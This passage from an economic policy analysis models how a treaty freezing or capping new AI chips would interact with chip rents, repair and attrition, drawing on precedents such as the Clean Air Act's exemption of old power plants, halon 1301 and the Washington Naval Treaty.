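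The B300 is new, and the Chinese evidence on older chips is thinner. *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* (TrendForce, April 2026) reported that H100 rents had reached 80,000 to 90,000 yuan, including rack space. If that is the monthly price of an eight-chip server, as seems likely, each chip cost a little over $2 an hour, about the same as in the United States. An H200 system bought for 2.45 million yuan in February 2025 was worth 3 million after more than a year of use. TrendForce attributes the increase mainly to higher component prices, with memory rising the most.

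By early December, buyers of B300 servers in China were waiting several weeks or longer for delivery, two resellers told the South China Morning Post. A reseller in Shenzhen had none to sell or rent and could only offer older chips as substitutes: the H200, the H100 or the A100, a 2020 design. High prices for older chips also support the trade in China that repairs restricted chips with salvaged parts. At 3 million yuan for an eight-chip system, an H200 costs up to 375,000 yuan, so a repair at a tenth of that would still be cheap.

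China is not under a freeze, however. Nvidia shipped $2.4 billion of Hopper products there in the quarter that ended in October 2026, about 2% of its data centre revenue. Huawei and other Chinese companies make their own chips, and China's largest technology companies are moving much of their 2027 budgets to these domestic chips. Until November, Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres.

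A US rule that took effect on 19 November closed that last route by requiring data centres to get approval before giving Chinese AI companies access to large groups of advanced chips. In China, B300 rents rose by nearly 10% in about two weeks. Elsewhere, *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that data centre owners who had lost Chinese customers put B300s up for sale. The rule changed who could use the chips but not how many existed, so it created a shortage in China and a surplus elsewhere.

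### Differences between a shortage and a cap

The supply of AI chips was still growing fast in 2026. Nvidia reported data centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended in October, 110% more than a year earlier. Higher prices account for some of that growth, but CNAS estimates that the computing power of new AI chips was more than tripling each year. If rents for old chips could rise while so much new supply arrived, they would rise further under a freeze with the same demand.

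High prices also bring in more supply when the law allows it. Nvidia's commitments to buy parts and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Anyone renting an H100 in 2026 could expect this capacity to lower rents eventually. A lasting cap would remove that expectation and so change what an old chip is worth to a buyer.

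Suppose an H100 rents for $2.74 an hour, costs 20 cents an hour to run and is always busy, so it earns about $22,000 a year. If a buyer expects those earnings to halve every year as new chips arrive, five years of them are worth about $36,000 today at a 10% discount rate. If the buyer expects no new chips and steady earnings, the same five years are worth about $84,000. Buyers in a temporary shortage expect new chips to arrive eventually, so the prices they pay probably understate how much a permanent cap would raise the value of old chips.

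Weaker demand may have the opposite effect. RenewEconomy's *Spitting chips*, an analysis of who bears the financial risk of GPUs, estimates that token use was growing six- to tenfold a year and says this growth is unlikely to last even three more years. A treaty could also reduce demand, since governments worried enough to cap chips might limit the training of advanced models too, but nothing that happened in 2026 tested the two limits together.

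H100 rents also started from a low point in October 2025, and even after rising sharply they were still less than half their peak. One year of rents also doesn't measure wear, because only chips that still work can be rented out.

### What would make rents fall under a cap

RenewEconomy expects supply to catch up with demand around 2028, after which rents for old chips would fall to roughly what it costs to run them. A freeze would prevent rents from falling in this way. Under a count quota, they could still do so if each year's permitted chips were fast enough. Chips from countries outside the treaty would have the same effect if treaty members could buy or rent them.

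Rents could fall if software raised every chip's output faster than customers found uses for the extra tokens, though in 2026 demand absorbed the gains. Rents could also fall if investors lost confidence. Many specialist cloud companies run on borrowed money, and AI developers that could no longer raise funds to pay for computing would give up clusters like the 50,000 H200s that SpaceX was offering again.

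A ban on training would probably have the largest and fastest effect, because chips that had been training models would start competing for inference work. How far rents fell would depend on the elasticity of demand, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which customers increase their use when the price falls by 1%. If ε is constant, rent changes in proportion to

(supply for inference)^(−1 ÷ ε)

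Suppose training and research use 60% of all computing power and a treaty ends both (invented figures). The supply for inference then rises from 40% of the total to 100%, or 2.5 times as much. The results below start from a rent of $2.74 an hour.

| Elasticity of demand | Fall in rent | H100 rent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 84% | $0.44 |
| 1 | 60% | $1.10 |
| 2 | 37% | $1.73 |

SemiAnalysis describes demand for tokens as relatively inelastic for now, which would put it near the top of the table. When demand is inelastic, rents rise steeply in a shortage and fall just as steeply when chips suddenly become available.

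Even the largest of these falls would leave the rent at twice what an H100 costs to run. Cloud companies that had borrowed on the assumption of $2.74 an hour might go bankrupt, but whoever took over their chips would have reason to keep them running. The rent would have to fall by about 93% before an owner would retire a working H100. Until then, the chips would remain available for training if the treaty collapsed.

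## Earlier laws and treaties that limited new equipment and exempted old

High rents give the owner of an old chip good reason to repair it and keep it running. Owners of other equipment have faced a similar choice when laws or treaties set strict rules for new equipment and exempted what was already in use. These rules have covered cars, power plants, battleships, and the gas in aircraft fire extinguishers, and owners usually responded by keeping the old equipment longer.

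### Why owners keep exempted equipment longer

Economists call these laws vintage-differentiated regulation, because a machine's treatment depends on its age. In *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, Stavins (2005) reviewed the research on such rules in the United States and concluded that they delay the replacement of durable goods and make it more expensive to reduce pollution. In some cases they increased pollution for a while.

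His basic model has identical machines that cost more to maintain each year. M is the price of a new machine, R is its yearly revenue after other running costs, C(t) is the cost of maintaining it at age t, and r is the interest rate. In a competitive market, a new machine just repays its price over its life of T years:

∫₀ᵀ [R − C(t)] × exp(−rt) dt = M

The owner scraps a machine when a year's maintenance costs as much as the machine brings in that year, or C(T) = R. A rule that makes new machines more expensive raises M. People then buy fewer new machines until R rises enough to make buying worthwhile again, and the higher R makes old machines worth maintaining for longer.

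If we ignore interest and assume that maintenance costs rise by a fixed amount m each year, the two conditions give

T = √(2M ÷ m)

If m is $1,000, owners keep an $8,000 machine for four years. If a rule raises the price to $12,500, they keep it for five years, and at $18,000 they keep it for six. Under a freeze, nobody can buy a new machine at any price, so only demand limits how high R can go.

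In this model, new machines are no better than old ones, so the delay comes entirely from the higher price. A freeze on AI chips would add a second cause of delay, because better designs would also stop coming out.

Howard Gruenspecht, an American economist, worked out the argument for cars in the early 1980s. Under his rule, an owner scraps a broken car when

P − S < cost of repair

As an invented example, suppose a broken car would sell for $500 as scrap or $3,000 in working order, and the repair costs $2,700. The repair would add only $2,500 to the car's value, so the owner scraps it. If stricter emission standards make new cars more expensive, some buyers will look for used ones instead, which pushes up used-car prices. Once the car would sell for more than $3,200 in working order, the owner repairs it.

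According to Stavins, Gruenspecht then estimated that the US emission standards for 1981 cars reduced new car sales by 2–5% over the first five years. Because more old cars stayed on the road, carbon monoxide emissions over the first four years were about 1% higher than they would have been without the standards, and hydrocarbon emissions were up to 2% higher. Nitrogen oxide emissions fell from the start. By 1990, carbon monoxide emissions were 4.5% below the level expected without the standards, and hydrocarbon emissions were 15% below.

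Jacobsen and van Benthem, in *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy*, later measured how scrapping responds to used-car prices. They tracked US vehicle registrations by model and age from 1999 to 2009. Scrapping can also affect prices, so they used price changes caused by changes in the cost of gasoline. More expensive gasoline raises the value of efficient used cars relative to inefficient ones. When a used car's value rose by 1%, its scrap rate fell by about 0.7%. In their model of US fuel-economy standards, 13–16% of the expected fuel savings disappeared because owners kept used vehicles for longer.

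In the same data, owners scrapped 10.3% of 15-year-old vehicles in a year. If their price doubled and the 0.7 figure still held, the rate would fall to about 6.3%. Owners of AI chips may respond to price more or less strongly than vehicle owners, but they too should scrap less when prices rise.

Stavins expects the delay to be greatest for equipment with a long natural economic life, such as power plants and buildings. AI chips currently have a short economic life, but a strict freeze would lengthen it.

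### Old power plants under the US Clean Air Act

The Clean Air Act of 1970 led to federal emission standards for new power plants. Units built before August 1971 were exempt unless their owners modified them. Congress exempted older units because it had evidence that adding pollution controls during construction was more efficient than adding them to every existing unit, according to *Air Pollution*, a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

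Congress also expected the old plants to close soon, since many were near the end of an estimated 30-year life, and assumed that cleaner plants would replace them, according to the trade journalist Abby Harvey. Power Magazine reports that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had assumed owners would have to replace all uncontrolled coal boilers within 15 to 25 years.

The old plants ran for much longer. According to the GAO, 57% of the fossil-fuel generating units operating in 2000 dated from before 1972. Legal scholars Richard Revesz and Jack Lienke report in *The Tragic Flaw of the Clean Air Act* (The Regulatory Review, 2016) that by 2012 more than three-quarters of US coal capacity was over 30 years old, almost 40% was over 40, and close to 20% was over 50.

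These ages alone do not prove that the exemption kept the plants open. *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025) used differences between state limits on sulphur dioxide to estimate the exemption's effect. The exemption lowered a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by an estimated 2.4 percentage points, or 60%. This implies that about 1.6% of exempted boilers retired each year, instead of 4%. If those rates stayed constant, half the boilers would retire within 43 years instead of 17.

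The exempted boilers also ran about 1,150 more hours a year. New coal plants had to run expensive equipment to clean their exhaust gases, so utilities had reason to use old plants more. Owners of exempted chips might similarly use them more. Delta's A100s, for example, were idle about half the time.

A plant lost its exemption if its owner made a major modification that increased emissions. Routine maintenance, repair and replacement did not count, but Stavins describes the line between upkeep and improvement as "murky". In November 1999 the Justice Department sued seven electric utilities for breaking the rules on modifications, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Air Quality and Electricity* (2000). The government argued that the utilities had passed off large life-extension projects as routine maintenance. The alleged violations included work on fans, boiler tubes and water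 heaters, a list that Power Magazine likened to a maintenance department's ordinary jobs.

The courts took years to resolve these disputes. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled on a related case against Duke Energy, over whether to measure an increase in emissions by the hour or by the year. A repaired boiler may emit no more per hour than before but more per year, because it breaks down less often. A repaired AI chip raises the same problem, because its peak speed stays the same but it does more work in a year.

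Stavins writes that the rule also led owners to avoid efficiency upgrades that might have ended their exemption. *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, a study of coal plants, found some evidence that the risk of enforcement reduced investment in the plants.

Coal's share of US electricity eventually fell quickly, from 53% in 2000 to 23% in 2021 (EPA, 2023), and natural gas overtook coal in 2016. Coal plants rarely have a planned retirement age. According to Modern Power Systems, they mostly close when they cost more to run than they are expected to earn or are worth to the grid. This can happen when cheaper technology arrives or new rules require more investment.

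One of the fastest rounds of coal plant closures followed a rule that also applied to old plants. Nearly 20 gigawatts of coal capacity closed between January 2015 and April 2016 to comply with limits on mercury and other toxic emissions, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence. A treaty that froze new chips would probably need a similar rule for old chips if it were also meant to eliminate the existing stock.

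Old coal plants became outdated more slowly than AI chips do. The fuel efficiency of coal plants stopped improving in the 1970s, according to research that Stavins cites, so a utility lost little efficiency by keeping an old one. Each recent generation of Nvidia chips has done 1.6 to 2 times as much work per kilowatt as the one before. If a cap allowed enough new chips, exempted chips would probably be replaced faster than old coal plants were. But the Clean Air Act only made new plants more expensive, while a freeze would ban new chips, which should discourage owners from scrapping old ones much more strongly.

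Power plants are also easier to repair than chips, because a utility can replace a boiler piece by piece, but nobody can replace worn-out wiring inside a processor. But repairs to chips inside a data centre would be even harder to check than work on power stations, which are easy for inspectors to find, and the government still spent years arguing over what utilities had done to theirs.

Revesz and Lienke add that companies with an exemption keep lobbying to protect and extend it, so the concession does not end their opposition to the law. Revesz and Lienke also doubt that Congress had to concede so much. The Clean Water Act of 1972 gave existing factories five years to meet a fairly lax standard, then six more to meet one almost as strict as the standard for new factories. Congress could impose those deadlines on factory owners, but treaty negotiators would have less leverage because a country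 with many chips could refuse to sign.

### Halon in aircraft

Halon 1301 is a gas that puts out fires without leaving a residue or damaging electrical equipment. It also destroys the ozone layer, so developed countries stopped making it in 1994 under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, and world production ended in 2010 (Lieb, *Halon Sustainment*, an article for a fire safety consultancy). Owners could keep, recycle and sell existing gas. Civil aircraft, nuclear power plants, armed forces and older oil and gas facilities still rely on it.

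Halon 1301 is the closest of these cases to a freeze on new chips, because production stopped and the existing stock remained legal. More than 30 years after developed countries stopped production, aircraft still need it to protect their engines and cargo holds, according to the *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2026) by TEAP, the treaty's technical advisers. The panel has estimated the remaining stock four times since 2015. "Available" gas means gas that owners of essential systems can use for refills.

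| Estimate made in | Total stock (tonnes) | Available (tonnes) | Available gas runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 42,000 | 15,500 | 2036–2056 |
| 2018 | 37,750 | 12,500 | 2032–2054 |
| 2022 | 34,310 | 7,620 | 2030–2049 |
| 2026 | about 31,000 | 4,170–8,592 | 2031–2039 |

Between 2015 and 2022 the total stock of gas fell by about 3% a year, while the reserve available for refills fell by about 10% a year and roughly halved. The reserve fell faster because owners draw on it to refill systems that leak or go off, which keeps the systems in use full. A fleet of AI chips would follow the same pattern if its owner replaced failed chips with spares.

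The reserve has run down faster than the advisers expected in 2015, when they thought it might last until 2056. They now expect it to run out in about 2035. Even so, it would have served aviation for about 40 years after developed countries stopped production.

Halon 1301 is now scarce enough to be worth stealing. A 2015 estimate suggested that scrapped ships could yield 200 to 300 tonnes of it a year, but shipbreakers in Bangladesh and India reported only 22 tonnes over the last three years. TEAP found that shipowners often remove the cylinders before scrapping to supply their other ships, and that thieves take some for resale. Old AI chips would also be valuable under a freeze, and they are even easier to carry away than halon cylinders.

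Other policies have accidentally reduced the supply of halon 1301. In the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/4*, the treaty's members noted with concern that some owners were destroying the gas to earn carbon credits and that recycled gas was difficult to ship across borders. A chip treaty could cause similar problems if it restricted trade in used chips or spare parts.

Aviation has also struggled to meet deadlines for giving up halon. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, had planned to require alternatives in the cargo holds of new aircraft designs from 2024. In 2025 its members asked for a proposal for a later date. They also raised the possibility of requesting an "essential use" exemption under the Montreal Protocol, which would let the industry obtain newly made halon. Safety is a strong argument for such an exemption, and owners of failing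 AI chips might make a similar argument if the chips serve hospitals or power grids.

Regulators made more progress where a substitute existed. The European Union required portable extinguishers on aircraft to be halon-free by 31 December 2025, according to *End-of-year milestone on phase-out of halon extinguishers*, an article from the EU's aviation safety agency. Substitutes were available for those extinguishers, so airlines did not need to keep using the old stock.

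Halon lasts better than chips because it does not wear out in its cylinder and recyclers can purify it for reuse, while a dead chip can at most supply parts for others. When owners use halon or let it leak, scientists can estimate total emissions from the amount in the air, and TEAP's model of the stock agrees well with their measurements. Inspectors would have no comparable way to check how many chips remained in a country, so they would have to rely much more on inventories and site visits.

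### Battleships under the Washington Naval Treaty

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited new warships and set rules for when a navy could replace old ones. It capped the total tonnage of each country's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers).

| Country | Limit on capital ships (tons) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 |
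| France | 175,000 | 1.67 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 |

The treaty named the capital ships each country could keep, including 18 for the United States, 22 for Britain and 10 for Japan. The countries had to scrap many others, some of them still under construction. A navy could replace a capital ship 20 years after its completion and could start building the replacement three years before that. The new ship could not displace more than 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, which limited how much better it could be than the ship it replaced.

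The countries also agreed to start no new capital ships until November 1931, except that Britain could build two and France and Italy could start replacements from 1927. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended this building holiday to the end of 1936, again with an exception for France and Italy. Many ships therefore passed the age of 20 while their owners still could not replace them.

The London treaty also set replacement ages for smaller warships. A navy could replace a cruiser after 16 or 20 years and a destroyer after 12 or 16, depending on when it had started building the ship. It could replace a submarine after 13 years.

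Battleships had gone out of date much faster before these treaties. When Britain completed HMS Dreadnought in 1906, its heavy guns and steam turbines made earlier battleships obsolete almost at once. Navies raced to build larger ships with bigger guns, and within a few years newer designs had outclassed Dreadnought too. The existing stock of battleships lost its importance quickly, but it did so while navies kept building newer ships.

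During the Washington treaty's pause in battleship building, navies kept their old ships and improved them. The treaty allowed them to add up to 3,000 tons to each ship for protection against aircraft and submarines, but it barred most changes to heavy guns and side armour. Navies also installed better engines and boilers. By 1937 Japan had twice rebuilt the Kongō, which entered service in 1913, and the ship could reach about 30 knots, faster than when it was new. Software upgrades could likewise make exempted chips faster than when they were new.

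The United States commissioned no new battleships between December 1923 and April 1941. All eight of its battleships at Pearl Harbor in December 1941 had entered service between 1916 and 1923. The USS Arkansas, which dated from 1912, reached the treaty's replacement age in 1932 and was still bombarding the French coast in 1944.

The exempted fleets shrank in the 1930s only because governments agreed to reduce them. Under the London treaty, Britain gave up five capital ships, the United States three and Japan one, which left them with 15, 15 and 9, exactly the 5:5:3 ratio. Age alone would not have closed the gap, because each country was allowed to replace its old ships up to its own limit.

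Japan resented its lower limit and gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty. The treaty expired at the end of 1936, and all the major naval powers soon began building battleships again. It had lasted less than 15 years, which was shorter than the time a battleship had to serve before its owner could replace it.

Competition also moved to ships that the Washington treaty covered less strictly. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but not the number of cruisers a country could build. The main naval powers built many ships close to those limits, until the London treaty capped the total for the United States, Britain and Japan. Developers under a chip cap might similarly buy gaming chips or other processors that the treaty's definition doesn't cover.

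Battleships were far easier to monitor than chips, because they took years to build and were based in known ports. Even so, Japan built cruisers well over the 10,000-ton limit, because foreign observers could count ships but not weigh them. Inspectors of AI chips would have to both find the chips and confirm what each one could do.

Chips were also improving much faster in 2026 than battleships were in 1922, so a right to replace them would be worth more. A navy that replaced a ship under the treaty got a better one, but the treaty limited its size. If a chip treaty limited only the number of chips, an incumbent could replace an A100 with a B200 and get about seven times the peak speed.

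## How fast an exempted stock loses its weight under different caps

Ageing did not close the gap between the battleship fleets of Japan and the United States. Whether it would close the gap between the chip stocks of two AI powers depends on how many new chips a cap allows and who gets them. A simple two-party model can show how much each factor matters. Its results are calculated from stated assumptions and are not forecasts.

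### Two parties and one attrition rate

The incumbent starts with 10 units of computing power and the latecomer with 1. Both lose a share λ of their stock each year, and each may receive a steady supply of s new units a year. A party's stock S therefore changes at the rate

dS/dt = s − λS

and after t years it is

S(t) = S₀ × exp(−λt) + s × [1 − exp(−λt)] ÷ λ

The first term is what remains of the exempted stock. The second is the new supply since the cap began, minus the new chips that have already failed. If no chips fail, the second term is s × t.

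The starting ratio of 10 to 1 is a round number, a little higher than the real ratio between the United States and China. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 and China 10%, which gives about 7 to 1. If the 11 units stood for the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025, one unit would be about 1.8 million. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has a capacity of about 1.5 million, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

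The model assumes that both parties keep every working chip in use, that neither can smuggle chips or rent them abroad, and that a chip is equally likely to fail at any age. It also assumes that a unit of computing power is equally useful to both sides, although better software could let one side do more with each unit.

Replacement records from data centres suggest attrition of 1–5% a year for the first several years. The calculations below also use 20% as a pessimistic case.

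### A freeze

Under a freeze, s is zero for both parties, and the ratio between them is

10 × exp(−λt) ÷ [1 × exp(−λt)] = 10

The attrition rate does not change the ratio between the incumbent's stock and the latecomer's. After ten years at 5% attrition, the incumbent has 6.1 units and the latecomer has 0.61. At 20%, they have 1.4 and 0.14. The world has much less computing power in the second case, but the incumbent still has ten times as much as the latecomer.

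The loss could still matter if some project needed a minimum amount of computing. Suppose a training run needs 5 units, more than the latecomer ever has. The incumbent could carry it out during the first 14 years of the freeze at 5% attrition, but only during the first three and a half years at 20%.

If the two parties lose chips at different rates, the ratio changes:

ratio = 10 × exp[(λ_latecomer − λ_incumbent) × t]

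An incumbent may well lose chips at a lower rate than a latecomer. A larger fleet has more dead chips to take parts from, and its owner may have better access to the manufacturer's repair shops. If the incumbent loses 2% a year and the latecomer 5%, the ratio widens to 11.6 after five years and 13.5 after ten. If the latecomer loses 9%, the ratio reaches 20 after ten years.

Better repair could help the latecomer instead, but not much. Even if the latecomer never lost a chip while the incumbent lost 5% a year, the incumbent would have six times the latecomer's computing power after ten years.

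### All new chips go to the latecomer

Now suppose that the treaty allows q units of new computing power a year and gives them all to the latecomer. The latecomer catches up when its new chips make up for what remains of the original gap:

(A₀ − B₀) × exp(−λt) = q × [1 − exp(−λt)] ÷ λ

Here A₀ and B₀ are the two starting stocks. Solving for t gives

t = (1 ÷ λ) × ln[1 + λ(A₀ − B₀) ÷ q]

Without attrition, the catch-up time is (A₀ − B₀) ÷ q, or nine years if q is 1. The table gives the calculated times in years for other cases.

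| New units a year (q) | No attrition | 1% | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18 | 16.6 | 12.8 | 7.6 |
| 1 | 9 | 8.6 | 7.4 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| 6.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

Attrition helps the latecomer here because the incumbent has a larger stock and so loses more units. At 5% attrition, the incumbent loses about half a unit in the first year, while the latecomer loses only about a twentieth of a unit, plus a little of its new supply. But higher attrition also leaves the incumbent with a smaller stock by the time the latecomer catches up. When q is 1, the two stocks become equal at 6.9 units if attrition is 5% and at 3.6 units if it is 20%.

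In the last row, production continues at its pace before the cap. If the world's computing power grows 2.5-fold in a year, 60% of the stock at the end of that year is new, or 6.6 units out of 11. A cap that held yearly production at that level and sent all of it to the latecomer would close the gap in less than a year and a half, whether or not chips wore out. Attrition has a large effect only under a tight cap, such as a quota of 1 unit, which is about 15% of that year's production.

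### Both sides get new chips

It would be hard to get an incumbent to accept a treaty that gave everything to the latecomer. If each side instead got 1 unit a year, the calculated ratio between their stocks would fall as follows.

| Attrition | At the start | After five years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 5% | 10 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 10 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

Most of the fall happens even if no chip ever breaks. The latecomer's stock grows from 1 unit to 6 in five years, while the incumbent's grows from 10 to 15. Without attrition, though, the incumbent will always be 9 units ahead. Whether the latecomer is better off therefore depends partly on whether the relative or absolute lead matters more. Relative capacity is probably a fair measure for serving users, but the incumbent's extra 9 units could still be decisive for a single very large training run.

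With attrition, each stock moves towards s ÷ λ, the size at which new chips exactly replace failures. Under a quota of 1 unit a year, that size is 20 units at 5% annual attrition and 5 units at 20%. An incumbent's stock of 10 units therefore grows to 12.2 units after five years at 5% attrition, but shrinks to 6.8 at 20%.

Negotiators could also divide new chips in proportion to existing stocks, which is a natural proposal for an incumbent to make. Let Q be the total quota. The incumbent then receives Q × A ÷ (A + B) a year, and the latecomer Q × B ÷ (A + B), so both stocks change by the same percentage:

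growth rate = Q ÷ (A + B) − λ

The ratio stays at 10, as it does under a freeze, no matter how generous the quota or how fast chips fail.

The next table shows the calculated position after five years at 5% attrition. The world gets 2 new units a year, except under the freeze. The last column is the share of all computing power that comes from chips the incumbent held when the cap began. That share starts at 91%.

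| Who gets the new chips | Incumbent | Latecomer | Ratio | Share from the incumbent's exempted chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (freeze) | 7.8 | 0.8 | 10 | 91% |
| Only the latecomer | 7.8 | 9.6 | 0.8 | 45% |
| Each side equally | 12.2 | 5.2 | 2.3 | 45% |
| In proportion to stocks | 15.8 | 1.6 | 10 | 45% |
| Only the incumbent | 16.6 | 0.8 | 21 | 45% |

In the last four rows, the exempted chips lose half their weight in the world total at the same speed, but the incumbent's lead ranges from nothing to 21:1. New chips can reduce the weight of the exempted stock without ending the incumbent's advantage, because the incumbent may be receiving many of the new chips too.

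### Quotas that count chips

The quotas so far have been compute quotas. Now suppose that each side has a count quota, that its new chips provide computing power at a rate of 1 unit a year when the cap begins, and that this rises at a continuous rate g as chips improve. After t years, the surviving new chips on each side provide

[exp(gt) − exp(−λt)] ÷ (g + λ)

If g is 0.3, each year's chips are about 35% more powerful than the last. With 5% attrition, five years of new chips are worth 10.6 units, compared with 4.4 if chips don't improve. The incumbent then has 18.4 units and the latecomer 11.4, a ratio of 1.6. Total computing power has grown from 11 units to 30 despite the cap.

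Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that speed in 16-bit arithmetic had risen by 36% a year, which is almost the same as the rate of 0.3 used here. Epoch AI puts the rise in raw operations per second at only about 20% a year. Shorter number formats and tensor cores, which are circuits specialised for AI arithmetic, provided further gains.

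Both figures are long-run trends, and recent chips have improved faster. The 16-bit speeds of Nvidia's A100 from 2020 and B200 from 2024 imply growth of 64% a year. Epoch AI's quarterly sales estimates, which use 8-bit arithmetic, go back far enough for only two makers, Nvidia and Google. Their chips averaged 0.60 H100-equivalents of computing power in the third quarter of 2023, 0.62 a year later and 1.75 a year after that. Computing power per chip therefore grew by an average of 71% a year, but nearly all of the growth came in the second year, when Nvidia's sales shifted to its Blackwell chips.

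| Improvement per chip | Yearly rise | Calculated ratio after five years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 2.3 |
| Raw operations per second | 20% | 1.9 |
| 16-bit speed, long-run trend | 36% | 1.6 |
| A100 to B200 | 64% | 1.3 |
| Average Nvidia or Google chip sold, 2023–2025 | 71% | 1.3 |

A count quota might do little to restrain computing power in a year when a new generation of chips arrives. In the same sales estimates, across all the makers they cover, the number of chips sold rose by about 20% between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, while their total computing power nearly tripled. The shift to more powerful chips has continued. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and that the computing power of those shipments doubled.

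A count quota would also give buyers a reason to choose the largest chip available, even if it was poor value for money. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at its launch in 2016 but has roughly 200 times the performance, according to Epoch AI. A buyer limited to 10,000 chips would gladly pay the difference. Performance per permitted chip could therefore improve faster than the historical trend, at least at first, although a cap that shrank the market might leave chipmakers with less money for new designs.

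Other kinds of cap would need other rates. If a treaty limited the electricity that new chips could draw, the relevant figure would be energy efficiency, which has improved by about 40% a year, giving a ratio of 1.6 after five years. If it limited spending on chips, the relevant figure would be performance per dollar, which Epoch AI estimates has improved by 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), giving a ratio of 1.5.

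Even under a compute quota, new chips can improve in ways the quota doesn't count. H100-equivalents usually compare peak speeds, but memory and the links between chips also affect how much work gets done. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. If new chips keep making such uncounted gains, old ones will lose weight faster than the official totals show.

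### How fast the world's computing power has grown

The model gives every chip the same chance of failing, whatever its age, so the age of an exempted stock doesn't affect how long it lasts. If chips fail mainly when they are old, a young stock will last longer than an old one. A stock's age depends on how fast it grew before the cap.

In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Its earlier estimate, fitted to sales from 2022 to 2025, was 3.3-fold a year (90% confidence interval 2.7 to 4.1), doubling every seven months. The earlier figure is higher mainly because it includes 2023, when the first rush for H100s pushed growth to about sixfold.

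Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth is slowing further, but it is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin generation reached customers in large numbers.

Those estimates are for new sales. The total stock eventually grows at the same rate as sales if that rate holds steady, and it can grow faster for a while after a surge in sales. According to Epoch AI, the world's stock tripled in 2025 while new installations grew 2.7-fold. The total computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019, and Epoch AI finds that at this pace an older generation tends to make up less than half of the total about four years after its introduction.

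These totals count chips sold and do not subtract chips that have since failed or left service. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* justifies this by arguing that retirements have only a small effect while deliveries are growing so fast. That is reasonable for now, but under a freeze there would be no new deliveries, and only retirements would change the total.

### The age of an exempted stock

Suppose a stock multiplied by G every year before a freeze, and every chip dies at exactly L years old. After t years of freeze, the survivors are the chips that were younger than L − t when it began. Their share of the original stock is

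[1 − G^−(L − t)] ÷ [1 − G^−L]

If the exempted stock doubled every year before the cap and chips fail at six years old, 89% of the stock remains after three years and 51% after five. With Epoch AI's latest growth rate of 2.5 times a year, the figures rise to 94% and 60%.

Epoch AI's quarterly estimates of actual sales imply an even younger stock. If a freeze had begun on 1 October 2025, about 70% of the computing power sold since the start of 2022 would have been less than a year old, and 94% less than two years old. These shares are slightly too high because the data leave out Nvidia's chips from before 2022 and some other makers' chips from before 2024.

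| Growth before the freeze | Left after 3 years | After 4 years | After 5 years | After 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold a year | 89% | 76% | 51% | 0% |
| 2.5-fold a year | 94% | 84% | 60% | 0% |
| 3.3-fold a year | 97% | 91% | 70% | 0% |
| Sales from 2022 to September 2025 | 99% | 94% | 70% | 0% |

Unlike under constant attrition, the stock here hardly shrinks for three years, and then most of it disappears in the fifth and sixth. Real chips would not all fail at the same age, so the drop would be less sudden. But a treaty review in the third year could find the exempted stock almost intact, and the parties could learn very little from it about how much would be left in the sixth.

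The assumed lifespan matters much more than the growth rate. The calculations below keep growth at 2.5-fold a year and change the age at which every chip dies.

| Age at which every chip dies | Left after 3 years | After 5 years | After 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 years | 94% | 60% | 0% |
| 8 years | 99% | 94% | 60% |
| 10 years | almost 100% | 99% | 94% |

One extra year of chip life delays the whole decline by a year. Faster growth before the freeze, 3.3-fold instead of 2-fold, delays the loss of half the stock by less than six months.

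Two stocks of different ages would shrink at different rates. A fast-growing developer's computing capacity can be young. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's grew about fourfold a year, from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Suppose the incumbent's stock had quadrupled every year before a freeze, the latecomer's had only doubled, and every chip fails at six years old. The ratio of the incumbent's stock to the latecomer's would rise from 10 to 11 after three years and to almost 15 after five. If the growth rates were swapped, it would fall to about 7 after five years.

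A fixed lifespan also changes how quickly a latecomer can catch up when it receives all the new chips. With 1 new unit a year and pre-cap growth of 2.5-fold on both sides, it catches up after 5.1 years if chips fail at six years, 7.8 years if they fail at ten, and 7.4 years under constant attrition of 5%.

### The assumptions that matter most

In the baseline case, each side gets 1 unit a year, 5% of chips fail each year and new chips do not improve. The ratio after five years is 2.3. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

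| Input | Range | Calculated ratio after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Attrition, likely range | 1% to 5% | 2.5 to 2.3 |
| Attrition, wide range | 1% to 20% | 2.5 to 1.9 |
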